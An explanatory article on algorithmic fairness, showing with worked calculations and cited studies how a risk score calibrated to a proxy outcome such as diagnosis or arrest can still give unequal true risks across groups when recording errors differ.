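# Why a predictor calibrated to a proxy outcome can still be unfair on the true outcome

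## True outcomes, proxy outcomes and what calibration checks

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome, now or later, such as a disease, an unpaid loan or a new offence. Hospitals, lenders, courts and child welfare agencies use these scores to decide whom to treat, fund, detain or investigate. Auditors who want to know whether a score is fair to different groups, such as men and women, usually compare it with the outcome the institution has on record. That outcome is often a stand-in for the one that matters. If the stand-in is wrong more often for one group than for another, a score can match the recorded outcome in every group and still be unfair on the outcome the institution adopted it to predict.

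### From past records to a cutoff

To build a score, an analyst gathers records of past cases. Each record holds some features X, such as age, earlier diagnoses or earlier arrests, and an outcome Y, which for a yes-or-no matter equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A learning algorithm then searches for a function of the features whose values lie as close as possible to the outcomes. When squared error measures closeness, the best function is the conditional average, as the textbook chapter *Classification* explains:

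r(x) = E[Y | X = x]

For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the share of people with features x for whom Y equals 1. Real datasets rarely contain enough people with every combination of features to compute this share directly, so the algorithm approximates it with a score S. The institution computes S from each new person's features and selects the person if S exceeds a cutoff t. The right cutoff depends on how bad it is to wrongly select someone compared with wrongly passing someone over. It is one half if the two mistakes are equally bad, and higher if wrongly selecting someone is worse.

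Nothing in this procedure requires Y to be the thing the decision-maker cares about. It requires a column that somebody has filled in. Call the outcome the decision-maker cares about the true outcome, Y*, and the recorded variable that takes its place the proxy outcome, Y. Three pairs recur in the research on the subject:

- A hospital looking for the patients in greatest need predicts what each will cost.
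- A court worried about reoffending receives a prediction of rearrest.
- A clinic looking for people with a disease predicts who will receive the diagnosis.

Institutions use proxy outcomes mostly because the true outcomes are not recorded. Billing systems record every payment, but no system records need, and police data omit crimes that nobody reports. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) argues that such measurement errors affect virtually every setting in which institutions now use predictive algorithms. Even an outcome that seems factual, such as loan default, can depend on a choice of definition, because lenders recover different amounts of a debt at different times. The Federal Reserve data that *Classification* uses to examine credit scores therefore count a borrower as having performed badly if, within a set period,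 any account fell 90 days behind or a new collection account or public record item appeared.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that anyone who uses a proxy label adopts a measurement model, a set of assumptions about how the true outcome becomes the recorded one, and that developers often leave those assumptions unstated. They also distinguish wrong outcomes from missing ones. A court can observe rearrest only among the defendants it released, so its data lack outcomes for everyone it detained. Missing outcomes cause separate problems, and a single dataset can have both kinds, but a proxy can mislead even when every outcome is recorded.

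### Calibration, sufficiency and error rates

Write A for the group a person belongs to. A score is calibrated to Y within groups if, for every score value s and every group a,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

Under this condition, for example, 30% of women with a score of 0.3 have the recorded outcome, and so do 30% of men with that score. For an outcome measured in amounts, such as cost, the average E[Y | S = s, A = a] replaces the probability. The condition is appealing because, if it fails, two people with the same score have different risks of the recorded outcome depending on their group, and a decision-maker who knows this has a reason to treat them differently.

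Sufficiency is slightly weaker. It requires only that, among people with the same score, the outcome does not depend on group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b)

A score that runs from 1 to 10 cannot be a probability, but it satisfies sufficiency if each score value, such as 7, corresponds to the same recorded outcome rate in every group. Calibration within groups implies sufficiency. A sufficient score may not be calibrated, but replacing each score value with its recorded outcome rate, which is the same in every group, makes it calibrated. Some papers, including Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), use "calibration" to mean sufficiency, the weaker condition.

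Calibration is a weak requirement. A score that gave every person the average rate of their group would pass, although it would not distinguish between members of the same group. Ordinary training also tends to produce scores that are close to calibrated. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that, under reasonable conditions, a score's excess risk sets an upper bound on its departure from sufficiency. Excess risk is how much worse the score predicts than the best possible score. *Classification* gives an example in which a standard model, a random forest, was fitted to census data on income from California, Texas and Florida. With no fairness adjustment, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. The result depends on the features revealing group membership, directly or through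 other variables, but rich datasets usually do that. An institution that trains on cost or rearrest in the ordinary way can therefore expect to come close to passing a calibration check against that same proxy, so a pass is weak evidence that anyone has considered what the proxy measures.

Other fairness checks start from the outcome and look at the decision. At a cutoff t they use two rates:

True positive rate = P(S > t | Y = 1, A = a)

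False positive rate = P(S > t | Y = 0, A = a)

The true positive rate is the share of people with the recorded outcome whom the cutoff selects. The false positive rate is the share of people without that outcome whom the cutoff selects. Groups have equal error rates when both rates are the same in each group.

Auditors also look at the positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | S > t, A = a), which is the share of selected people who have the outcome. Calibration does not make this share equal across groups. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5, everyone selected from one group scores 0.6, and everyone selected from the other scores 0.9. If the score is perfectly calibrated, the predictive values are 60% and 90%. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) treats this as a general problem with applying a single cutoff, which remains even if the scores are the true probabilities.

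When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a score generally cannot be calibrated in each group and also have equal error rates. This conflict is separate from the proxy problem, because it arises even when the recorded outcome is the true one.

Two proofs established it, both prompted in part by the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores among people with the outcome, and equal average scores among people without it. All three can hold together only if the groups have the same outcome rate or the features predict perfectly. Chouldechova worked with decisions at a cutoff. Within any group, if p is the outcome rate, PPV the positive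 predictive value, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a predictor has a positive predictive value (PPV) and a true positive rate (TPR) of 60% in each of two groups. If the outcome rate is 50% in one group and 40% in the other, their false positive rates are 40% and about 27%, respectively. Adjusting the score cannot remove this gap while PPV and TPR stay equal across the groups.

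Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, have since quantified this conflict. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score calibrated over the whole population, they show that miscalibration between groups and imbalance in average scores, when weighted appropriately, add up to the score's mean squared error times the difference in group make-up between people with the outcome and people without it. A more accurate score therefore leaves less total unfairness to divide between the two. They also cite earlier work in which a calibrated score is used to make decisions with equal error rates. This is possible because calibration applies to the score and equal error rates apply to the decisions, which is one reason for the word "generally" above. All these quantities, including accuracy, are calculated for whichever outcome the analyst puts into the formula, which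 in practice is Y.

### When the record is wrong

Measurement error in the outcome is any difference between Y and Y*. For a yes-or-no outcome, two numbers describe it in each group:

Detection rate: d(a) = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, A = a)

False-record rate: f(a) = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0, A = a)

The detection rate, which epidemiologists call sensitivity, is the chance that a true case is recorded as a case. The false-record rate is the chance that someone who is not a case is recorded as one, and epidemiologists call one minus this rate specificity. Ordinary errors can lower the detection rate or raise the false-record rate. For disease, the PPR Panel, the pesticides panel of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), lists laboratory error, detection bias, inconsistent coding in databases and faulty recall.

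Error is one-sided when records are wrong in only one direction. If the police miss some offences but never arrest an innocent person, the false-record rate is zero and the detection rate is below one. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, make this assumption about rearrest and call the people the police miss "hidden recidivists". They acknowledge that the assumption is implausible in practice but use it to keep the mathematics readable. Error is two-sided when both kinds of mistake occur, as when doctors miss a disease in some patients and diagnose it in others who don't have it.

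The distinction between differential and non-differential error matters more for fairness. Error is non-differential when people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a wrong record whatever their group, and differential when that chance depends on group. EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* makes the same distinction for medical research, but compares people exposed and not exposed to a hazard instead of demographic groups. Non-differential error can be large and can affect cases and non-cases unequally. For example, if doctors missed 40% of cases in every group and never diagnosed a case that wasn't there, their error would still be non-differential. When the outcome is an amount, error is differential if people with equal true need have different average recorded amounts depending on their group.

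Simple arithmetic shows how far differential error can distort a comparison. If p*(a) is the true rate in group a, the recorded rate is

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = d(a) × p*(a) + f(a) × (1 − p*(a))

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who are truly ill, and doctors never diagnose a healthy person. If doctors detect 90% of cases in the first group and 60% in the second, the records show 180 patients in the first and 120 in the second, even though the groups have the same amount of illness. If the second group instead has 300 people who are ill, the records show 180 patients in each group, even though the second has 50% more illness. Nobody can tell from the recorded counts alone whether the groups have the same amount of illness.

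Evidence from medicine and traffic enforcement suggests that such differences occur. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) cites medical research in which doctors missed heart disease more often in women than in men, and more often mistook it for a mental health condition. The traffic evidence is of a rarer kind because researchers had an independent measure of the behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate how much people actually sped. Speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after the researchers adjusted for this estimate.

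Researchers define "label bias" differently. Broadly, it means systematic error in the outcome variable that analysts use to train or test a model. Zhang and colleagues use the term only for errors that differ between groups, which Fogliato and colleagues call "target variable bias". Fogliato and colleagues also let the chance of a wrong record vary with a person's features as well as their group. For example, the police might miss young first offenders more often than older offenders with long records. A single detection rate per group is then only an average and can hide large differences within the group.

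### What follows about the true outcome

An auditor with the usual data can check whether E[Y | S = s, A = a] equals s in every group. But fairness depends on E[Y* | S = s, A = a], so we need to know what calibration to Y in every group implies about Y*.

More accurate prediction does not remove the problem. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and then lists the worries that remain. A model that predicted arrests perfectly, for example, would still be predicting arrests rather than the true outcome. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider bias from this source harder to detect than other kinds. This is plausible, because an auditor's usual checks all use the same proxy labels that the model was trained on.

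Researchers and institutions can respond to an imperfect proxy in five broad ways. They can accept it, either because cost or rearrest matters in its own right or because nothing better is available. They can replace it with a recorded measure closer to the true outcome. They can combine several imperfect measures in a statistical model of the unobserved outcome. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026), for example, uses extra proxies that the reporting bias does not affect. They can bound the error, as Fogliato and colleagues do by calculating how many hidden recidivists would overturn a finding of fairness. Or they can correct for the error during training, as Zhang and colleagues attempt with a penalty term based on each group's error rates.

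## Why calibration to the proxy does not carry over to the true outcome

An auditor can't calculate the true outcome rate at a given score from the recorded rate without knowing how often the records are wrong for people with that score. A short calculation relating the two rates shows that people with equal scores can have very different true risks.

### From recorded risk to true risk

Take the people in group a who have score s. Let d be the detection rate and f the false-record rate among these people in particular, which may differ from the rates for the whole group. The formula for a group's recorded rate also holds at a single score:

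P(Y = 1 | s, a) = d × P(Y* = 1 | s, a) + f × [1 − P(Y* = 1 | s, a)]

or, after collecting terms,

P(Y = 1 | s, a) = f + (d − f) × P(Y* = 1 | s, a)

If the score is calibrated to the proxy, the left side equals s. Solving for the true risk then gives

P(Y* = 1 | s, a) = (s − f)/(d − f)

Epidemiologists call this inversion the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study put the test's detection rate at 94.1% and its false-record rate at 3.1%. The formula then gives a true prevalence of 2.4%, less than half the recorded figure. Good values of d and f are hard to get, however. The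 standard error here was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because the false-record rate came from only 32 uninfected people.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses the same inversion at each score value. It assumes that, among people with the same true outcome, the chance of a wrong label does not vary with the score. This makes d and f constant within a group. The formula does not require this assumption, but most of the examples below adopt it.

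Suppose a clinic's score is calibrated to diagnoses in two groups. Doctors never diagnose a healthy person, so f = 0 and the true risk is s/d. They detect 90% of cases in the first group and 60% in the second. If we take 1,000 people with a score of 0.30 from each group, 300 in each group have a diagnosis, so the score is calibrated to diagnoses in both. But those 300 are 90% of the ill people in the first group and 60% in the second, so about 333 people are ill in the first and 500 in the second. The true risks are 0.33 and 0.50, a residual disparity of 17 percentage points.

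False records have the opposite effect because they add people without the outcome to the recorded cases. The table gives the true risk at a score of 0.30 for several pairs of error rates.

| Detection rate | False-record rate | True risk at a score of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Edwards and colleagues note that the formula fails when d equals f, because a record that is equally likely for cases and non-cases carries no information about who is a case. A true risk must lie between 0 and 1, so a calibrated score must lie between f and d. For example, if a group's false-record rate is 15% at every score, no one in it can have a calibrated score below 0.15.

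People in two groups who have the same score have the same true risk only if (s − f)/(d − f) is equal for both groups. Groups with different error rates can meet this condition by coincidence. If one group has d = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and another has d = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the true risk at a score of 0.30 is 0.25 in both. But at a score of 0.50, it is 0.50 in the first group and 0.75 in the second. When the rates do not vary with the score, the true risk in each group is a straight line in s, and two different lines cross at most once. The true risks are therefore equal at every score only if both groups have the same d and the same f.

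### Equal errors change the level but not the comparison

If doctors detect 60% of cases in both groups and never diagnose a healthy person, a score of 0.30 corresponds to a true risk of 0.50 in both. The score understates true risk by the same factor in each group, so it still satisfies sufficiency with respect to the true outcome, even though it is not calibrated to that outcome.

Whether the wrong level matters depends on how the institution uses the score. A hospital that offers 100 places to the 100 highest scorers will choose the same people whether or not it corrects the level, because the correction keeps everyone in the same order. A hospital that means to treat everyone with a risk above 30% will wrongly exclude people whose true risk is 40%, because their scores fall below its cutoff of 0.30. If it knew the detection rate, it could fix this by dividing every score by 0.6.

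The errors must be equal across groups at each score, though, not just on average. Two groups can have the same overall detection rate while doctors miss mild cases in one and severe cases in the other. People from different groups with the same score may then differ in true risk.

### One cutoff, two thresholds

An institution that applies one cutoff to everybody appears to hold everybody to the same standard. With a cutoff t on a score calibrated to the proxy, the implicit threshold for group a, meaning the true risk at which its members are in fact selected, is

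(t − f)/(d − f)

using that group's own error rates at the cutoff. In the clinic example, a cutoff of 0.30 selects members of the first group from a true risk of 0.33 and members of the second from 0.50.

Two patients with the same true risk can also receive different scores. Suppose each has a true risk of 0.40, and no healthy patient is recorded as ill. If doctors detect 50% of cases in the first patient's group and 75% in the second's, a score calibrated to diagnoses gives the first patient 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 and the second 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. Any cutoff between 0.20 and 0.30 selects only the second patient, although both are equally likely to be ill.

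Economists and statisticians already use thresholds of this kind to test human decisions for discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) develops a "threshold test" that estimates decision thresholds and risk distributions together, and applies it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. Comparing thresholds is more informative than comparing success rates, because success rates can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same threshold.

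Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a single threshold on true risk is often the right standard of fairness, since it treats similarly risky people similarly. They also show that even calibration to the true outcome can mask unequal thresholds. For example, a decision-maker can sort people into "low", "medium" and "high" risk using different dividing lines for each group, chosen so that each category has the same outcome rate in both groups. Someone has to choose those lines, through malice or carelessness, whereas a proxy whose error differs between groups produces unequal thresholds without anyone choosing them. The economist Gary Becker's definition of discrimination, which Corbett-Davies and Goel adopt, also covers this case because it includes decision-makers who are merely ignorant of people's true qualities.

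Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) examine diabetes screening in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*. They cite medical research suggesting that patients typically benefit from screening if their risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. They used a US health survey that gave participants a blood test and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. They trained a model to predict the doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity, then compared its scores with a fuller measure that counted anyone with either a diagnosis or a positive blood test. The model underestimated risk in every group, as expected when the proxy can only miss cases. It underestimated risk more for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients than for White patients, probably in part because of unequal access to health care.

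Suppose doctors had diagnosed 75% of cases in one group and 50% in another. A screening rule with a 1.5% cutoff on the predicted risk of diagnosis would then screen patients in the first group at a true risk of 2% or more, but patients in the second only at 3% or more. Patients with a true risk of 2.5% would be screened in the first group but not in the second, although screening would benefit both.

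### Outcomes measured in amounts

Cost, income and test scores are amounts, so they have no detection rate. For these outcomes, write the proxy as the true outcome plus an error:

Y = Y* + U

Take averages among people in group a with score s. If the score is calibrated to Y, then

E[Y* | s, a] = s − E[U | s, a]

Subtracting the same equation for group b removes s and leaves

E[Y* | s, a] − E[Y* | s, b] = −(E[U | s, a] − E[U | s, b])

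If a predictor is calibrated to the proxy within each group, two groups with the same score have the same average proxy outcome. Their average true outcomes then differ by the same amount as their average errors (proxy minus true outcome), but in the opposite direction. Suppose need and cost are both in dollars, and two groups of patients have a predicted cost of $10,000. If the first group's recorded costs exceed its needs by $500 on average and the second's fall short by $2,000, their average needs are $9,500 and $12,000.

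Such errors occur in ordinary data. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) cites a study of dating websites which found that both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. A model trained on the profiles could predict stated height well for both sexes. Yet if, at a given prediction, men overstate their height by 3 cm on average and women by 1 cm, the men with that prediction are on average 2 cm shorter than the women with the same prediction.

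This result also covers yes/no outcomes, where U is −1 for a missed case, 1 for a false record and 0 otherwise. At a score of 0.30 in the clinic example, doctors missed 33 cases per 1,000 people in the first group and 200 in the second. The average errors are −0.033 and −0.200, and the difference between them is the 17-point gap.

Elzayn and Goldin define miscalibration at a score as the difference between the groups' average outcomes among people with that score. The residual disparity is the same difference with Y* in place of Y. They summarise it over all scores with a weighted average that gives more weight to common scores that both groups share. A gap that favours one group at low scores can cancel a gap that favours the other at high scores, so the average can hide both.

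### Why better prediction of the proxy leaves the gap

A larger dataset lets an analyst estimate the recorded outcome rate at each score more precisely. In the clinic example, that rate would still be 30% in both groups after adding a million patients, because the new records would miss cases in the same proportions as the old ones. Jacobs and Wallach note that the average of many height measurements approaches a person's true height only if the ruler is unbiased. Hanada and Futami show that when several annotators label the same cases, such as doctors reading the same scans, neither averaging the labels nor taking a majority vote removes the bias in general.

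An analyst cannot work out the true risk from the recorded risk alone. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) assumes that doctors make no false diagnoses, so a group's recorded risk is its true risk multiplied by the chance that a true case in that group is diagnosed. A recorded risk of 0.30 fits a true risk of 0.33 with 90% detection and a true risk of 0.50 with 60% detection equally well. To choose between them, the analyst needs outside information or further assumptions.

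Even the best possible predictor of Y has this gap, so a better algorithm would not remove it. In the earlier example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who are ill, and doctors detect 90% of cases in the first group and 60% in the second. Suppose a model predicts every diagnosis perfectly, giving 1 to everyone who has one and 0 to everyone else. In the first group, 820 people score 0, of whom 20 are ill, or 2.4%. In the second, 880 people score 0, of whom 80 are ill, or 9.1%. (The detection rate depends on the score in this extreme case, so it is easier to count people than to use the formula.) The model makes no errors on the proxy, yet people who score 0 are almost four times as likely to be ill in the second group as in the first.

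Elzayn and Goldin show that a more accurate score has less total unfairness to divide between miscalibration and unequal errors. Their result assumes that, across the population as a whole, the score is calibrated to the outcome it predicts. In this example, the perfect predictor of diagnoses has no unfairness by this measure when the outcome is diagnosis. When the outcome is illness, the score is not calibrated even across the whole population, so the result does not apply.

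Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, compare a linear regression fitted to the proxy with one fitted to the true outcome, judging both by their mean squared error on the true outcome. The proxy regression's error is at least as large as the other regression's error plus a penalty, which comes from the relationship between the measurement error and the predictors or the true outcome. If the measurement error is unrelated to both, the penalty is zero. Otherwise, collecting more data does not remove it, and the proxy regression's mistakes about the true outcome are correlated with the predictors. If group membership is one of those predictors, or closely tied to them, the mistakes can differ systematically between groups.

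*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports a university admissions experiment in which a model learned this kind of error. The researchers took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale of 4 to 20, as the truth. They then created a biased proxy by adding points to men's scores and subtracting points from women's, and trained models to predict the proxy from the text of the applications. The models did not receive the applicants' gender. To measure bias, the researchers edited each application to present the applicant once as a man and once as a woman, and compared the two predictions.

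The researchers proved that this bias has two parts when a model predicts the biased scores as well as its inputs allow. One is the bias the model would have had if trained on the true scores. The other is the gap in average error between men and women, multiplied by how much the edits change the probability that the applicant is a man, given the model's inputs. In their data that probability changed by 91 percentage points, so the models learned nearly all of the bias in the proxy. When the researchers raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of 2.5 points each, the share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell to almost zero. Fitting these labels more closely would only have made a model reproduce the bias more accurately.

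Recalibration to the proxy can even create a gap between groups where none existed. Suppose people in two groups have a true risk of 0.50, and a score correctly gives them all 0.50. If the outcome is detected in 90% of cases in the first group and 60% in the second, the recorded rates are 45% and 30%. An auditor who trusts the records will conclude that the score overstates risk in both groups, and by more in the second. If the developer then recalibrates the score to the records, people with the same true risk receive 0.45 in the first group and 0.30 in the second. In experiments on partly simulated data, Hanada and Futami observed that recalibrating a model to noisy labels could worsen its calibration to the true labels.

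### Who is harmed

Whether a higher implicit threshold hurts a group depends on what happens to the people selected. When selection brings help, such as a screening test or a place in a care programme, the group whose cases are more often missed is worse off. In the clinic example, people with a true risk of 0.40 get help if they are in the first group but not if they are in the second. If the number of places is fixed, some go to people in the first group who need them less than people turned away from the second.

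Selection can also bring a penalty, such as detention before trial. The group with the lower detection rate then has the advantage, because its members must pose a greater true risk to reach the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how this could happen with arrest data. If the police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, they may arrest Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who commit the same offences. A model trained on arrests would then underestimate the risk posed by white defendants relative to others. For illustration, if the detection rate were 90% for Black defendants and 60% for white defendants, a cutoff of 0.30 would detain Black defendants whose true risk is at least 33% and white defendants whose true risk is at least 50%.

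False arrests would widen this gap. In the table above, raising the false-record rate from 5% to 15% lowers the implicit threshold from 29% to 20%. If the police mistakenly arrested members of one group more often, that group would face detention at a lower true risk, even if the police detected real offences equally well in both groups.

A lenient threshold also causes harm, which may fall on other members of the favoured group. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that when violent crime mostly harms people in the offender's own community, releasing high-risk defendants endangers their neighbours. Under-recording could therefore benefit members of a group as defendants but harm them as potential victims. The calculation shows which group faces the higher threshold, but judging the overall harm also requires knowing who is harmed by each kind of mistake.

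### Fairness concerns the construct

Other fairness checks have the same weakness as calibration. In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) state that when the target is an error-prone proxy, existing methods to assess and calibrate fairness "do not extend to the true target variable of interest". They propose a statistical model that combines several proxies.

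A score with equal true error rates in two groups can still fail an audit that measures error rates against a proxy. Suppose that each group has 1,000 people, of whom 400 are ill, and that a cutoff selects 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in both. Doctors detect 90% of cases in the first group and 50% in the second, whatever the patient's score, and make no false diagnoses. An auditor who uses diagnoses will count the missed cases as healthy, so each missed case that the cutoff selects is recorded as a false positive. The recorded false positive rate is then 92 out of 640, or 14%, in the first group and 220 out of 800, or 28%, in the second.

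Boeschoten and colleagues credit Jacobs and Wallach with observing that people usually think about fairness at a more abstract level than the proxy. Jacobs and Wallach borrow two terms from the social sciences. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as health, the risk of reoffending or a teacher's effectiveness. Its operationalization is the measurable quantity that an institution uses in its place. They argue that many of the harms described in the algorithmic fairness literature come directly from mismatches between the two, and that developers who treat them as the same thing lose sight of where the harm arises. A hospital's claim to treat patients fairly is about their health, so evidence about their bills supports the claim only if we also assume something about how bills relate to health.

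Social scientists have long tested such assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach recommend that computer scientists use the same methods. Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is the extent to which it captures the construct. A biased measure can be perfectly reliable. One common test of validity is to compare a new measure with established measures of the same construct, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this comparison can be falsely reassuring. COMPAS scores would probably agree with other scores that use arrests as a proxy for crimes, because they would all share the same error.

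If the recorded outcome is the one an institution cares about, Y and Y* are the same, d is 1, f is 0, and a calibration check tests the right outcome. An insurer setting next year's budget, for instance, may want to know what each patient will cost. But an institution that uses predicted costs to decide who needs care is making a claim about health, so it cannot defend the score this way. Even then, people may disagree about what the construct includes. Jacobs and Wallach note that there are several ways to understand how much a patient would benefit from a care programme, and they ask developers to state which one they mean. Until a developer does so, Y* and the claim that a score is fair with respect to it have no definite meaning.

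## Which kinds of error leave a group disparity in place

Records can be wrong more often for one group than for another even if nobody treats the groups differently. Some errors distort one fairness measure but leave another correct.

### Where unequal error comes from

Group membership can directly affect whether an outcome is recorded. If a doctor orders a heart test for a man but not for a woman with the same symptoms, her illness is less likely to enter the records because she is a woman.

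Recording can also depend on something that is more common in one group, such as living near a good clinic. Suppose doctors detect 90% of cases in one area and 50% in another, whatever the patient's group, and never diagnose a healthy person. Among ill people, 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second live in the area with better detection. The average detection rates are then

First group: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

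Second group: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

If, within each group, ill people are split between the areas in the same proportions at every score, the inversion formula gives the true risks. A score of 0.30 that is calibrated to diagnoses in both groups means a true risk of 0.30/0.82, or about 0.37, in the first group and 0.30/0.58, or about 0.52, in the second. The gap is 15 percentage points, even though every doctor ignored group.

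An auditor who knew only the two averages could not tell whether doctors were treating the groups differently. The remedy depends on the answer, since better staffing in the second area would close this gap but training doctors to ignore group would not. Data on where patients live would help. If the score is calibrated to diagnoses for each group within each area, people from the same area with the same score have the same true risk, regardless of group.

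Medical testing can produce both kinds of unequal error. Many clinical datasets treat a patient without a test result as healthy. For example, many models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, define it by laboratory results, so an untested patient counts as a negative. If T is 1 for people who get a test and 0 for everyone else, and the test is perfectly accurate, then

Y = Y* × T

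The false-record rate is zero, and the detection rate is the share of ill people who get a test.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) distinguishes two ways testing can differ between groups. Disparate censorship means the groups have different overall testing rates. Undertesting means members of one group are less likely to be tested than members of the other group with the same risk. Equal testing rates do not rule out undertesting. Suppose doctors test 300 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups, and each group includes 200 ill people. If they test 180 of the ill people in the first group and 120 in the second, the detection rates are 90% and 60%. Undertesting causes no missed cases if it affects only healthy people.

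Chang and colleagues also examine when undertesting makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. If the groups have the same mix of features, and the features indicate the same risk in both, a model that uses only those features ranks both groups equally accurately on the true outcome, because it cannot distinguish them. An audit against the records could still show a false disparity, because the undertested group would have fewer recorded cases at each score.

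If the groups differ in their features but the same features indicate the same risk in both, undertesting the lower-risk group produces no gap either. The proof assumes that the features determine exactly who is ill and that clinicians mostly test people above a risk threshold. Gaps can appear when clinicians undertest the higher-risk group, or when the same features indicate different risks in each group. For instance, a heart attack may cause different symptoms in women and men.

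### What a sufficiency check on the proxy implies

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, use causal diagrams to work out what a sufficiency check against a proxy implies about the true outcome. They divide proxies by the direction of causation:

- A downstream proxy is an effect of the true outcome (Y* → Y). Illness leads to diagnosis, and offending leads to arrest.
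- An upstream proxy is a cause of the true outcome (Y → Y*). High blood pressure leads to strokes, so a hospital might predict high blood pressure instead of waiting years to see who has a stroke.

A proxy is "graphically unbiased" if it meets the condition for its type, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "among people with the same":

Downstream: Y ⊥ A | Y*

Upstream: Y* ⊥ A | Y

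Suppose that, of the proxy and the true outcome, the later variable is independent of group given the earlier one. For a downstream proxy, this means that error is non-differential. For an upstream proxy, it means that people with the same proxy outcome have the same chance of the true outcome in every group. A proxy is graphically biased if a path connects group to the later variable without passing through the earlier one. A doctor who tests men more readily than women creates such a path, as do two clinics of unequal quality when the groups live in different places.

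The researchers also give a statistical definition, under which a proxy is biased if the best possible prediction of it from features and group violates sufficiency on the true outcome. The two definitions usually agree, but a proxy can be graphically biased without causing a violation. The table shows the researchers' results for a yes-or-no outcome. "Pass" means a score satisfies sufficiency with respect to the named outcome, and "fail" means it does not.

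| Proxy | Always true | True only with further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream, unbiased | A pass on Y* implies a pass on Y. A fail on Y implies a fail on Y*. | A pass on Y implies a pass on Y*. A fail on Y* implies a fail on Y. |
| Downstream, biased | Nothing | A pass on Y* implies a fail on Y. A pass on Y implies a fail on Y*. |
| Upstream, unbiased | A pass on Y implies a pass on Y*. A fail on Y* implies a fail on Y. | A pass on Y* implies a pass on Y. A fail on Y implies a fail on Y*. |
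| Upstream, biased | Nothing | A pass on Y implies a fail on Y*. A pass on Y* implies a fail on Y. |

(The published table words the final entry differently: a fail on Y* implies a pass on Y. That cannot be right in general, because a badly built score can fail on both.)

An auditor usually wants to infer that a predictor that passes a fairness test on the proxy Y also passes it on the true outcome Y*. This inference is always valid only when the proxy is upstream and unbiased. Diagnoses and arrests are downstream proxies, so the inference needs a further assumption even when their errors are unrelated to group.

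Mhasawade and colleagues do not fully state the further assumptions. For a yes-or-no outcome, the inversion formula shows that it is enough for everyone to have the same detection rate d and the same false-record rate f, with d different from f. Groups with equal recorded rates at a score then also have equal true rates at that score.

When an outcome has more than two levels, equal recorded rates can hide a group disparity even if the error rates at each level are the same for both groups. Suppose doctors diagnose half of mild cases, all severe cases and no healthy people in both groups. At some score, everyone in the first group is mildly ill, while half of the second group is healthy and half is severely ill. Both groups then have a recorded rate of 50%, although their health is very different.

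When a downstream proxy Y is biased, a score that passes the test on Y normally fails it on the true outcome Y*. But groups with different error rates can coincidentally have the same true risk at one score value, so a score that gave everyone that value could pass on both outcomes.

The blood pressure example shows how an upstream proxy can be biased. Suppose 40% of people at some score have high blood pressure in each of two groups. Of those people, 10% later have a stroke in the first group and 20% in the second, perhaps because treatment is worse there. If 2% of everyone else at that score has a stroke in both groups, the overall stroke risks are 5.2% and 9.2%, so the score isn't calibrated to strokes in both groups even though it is calibrated to high blood pressure.

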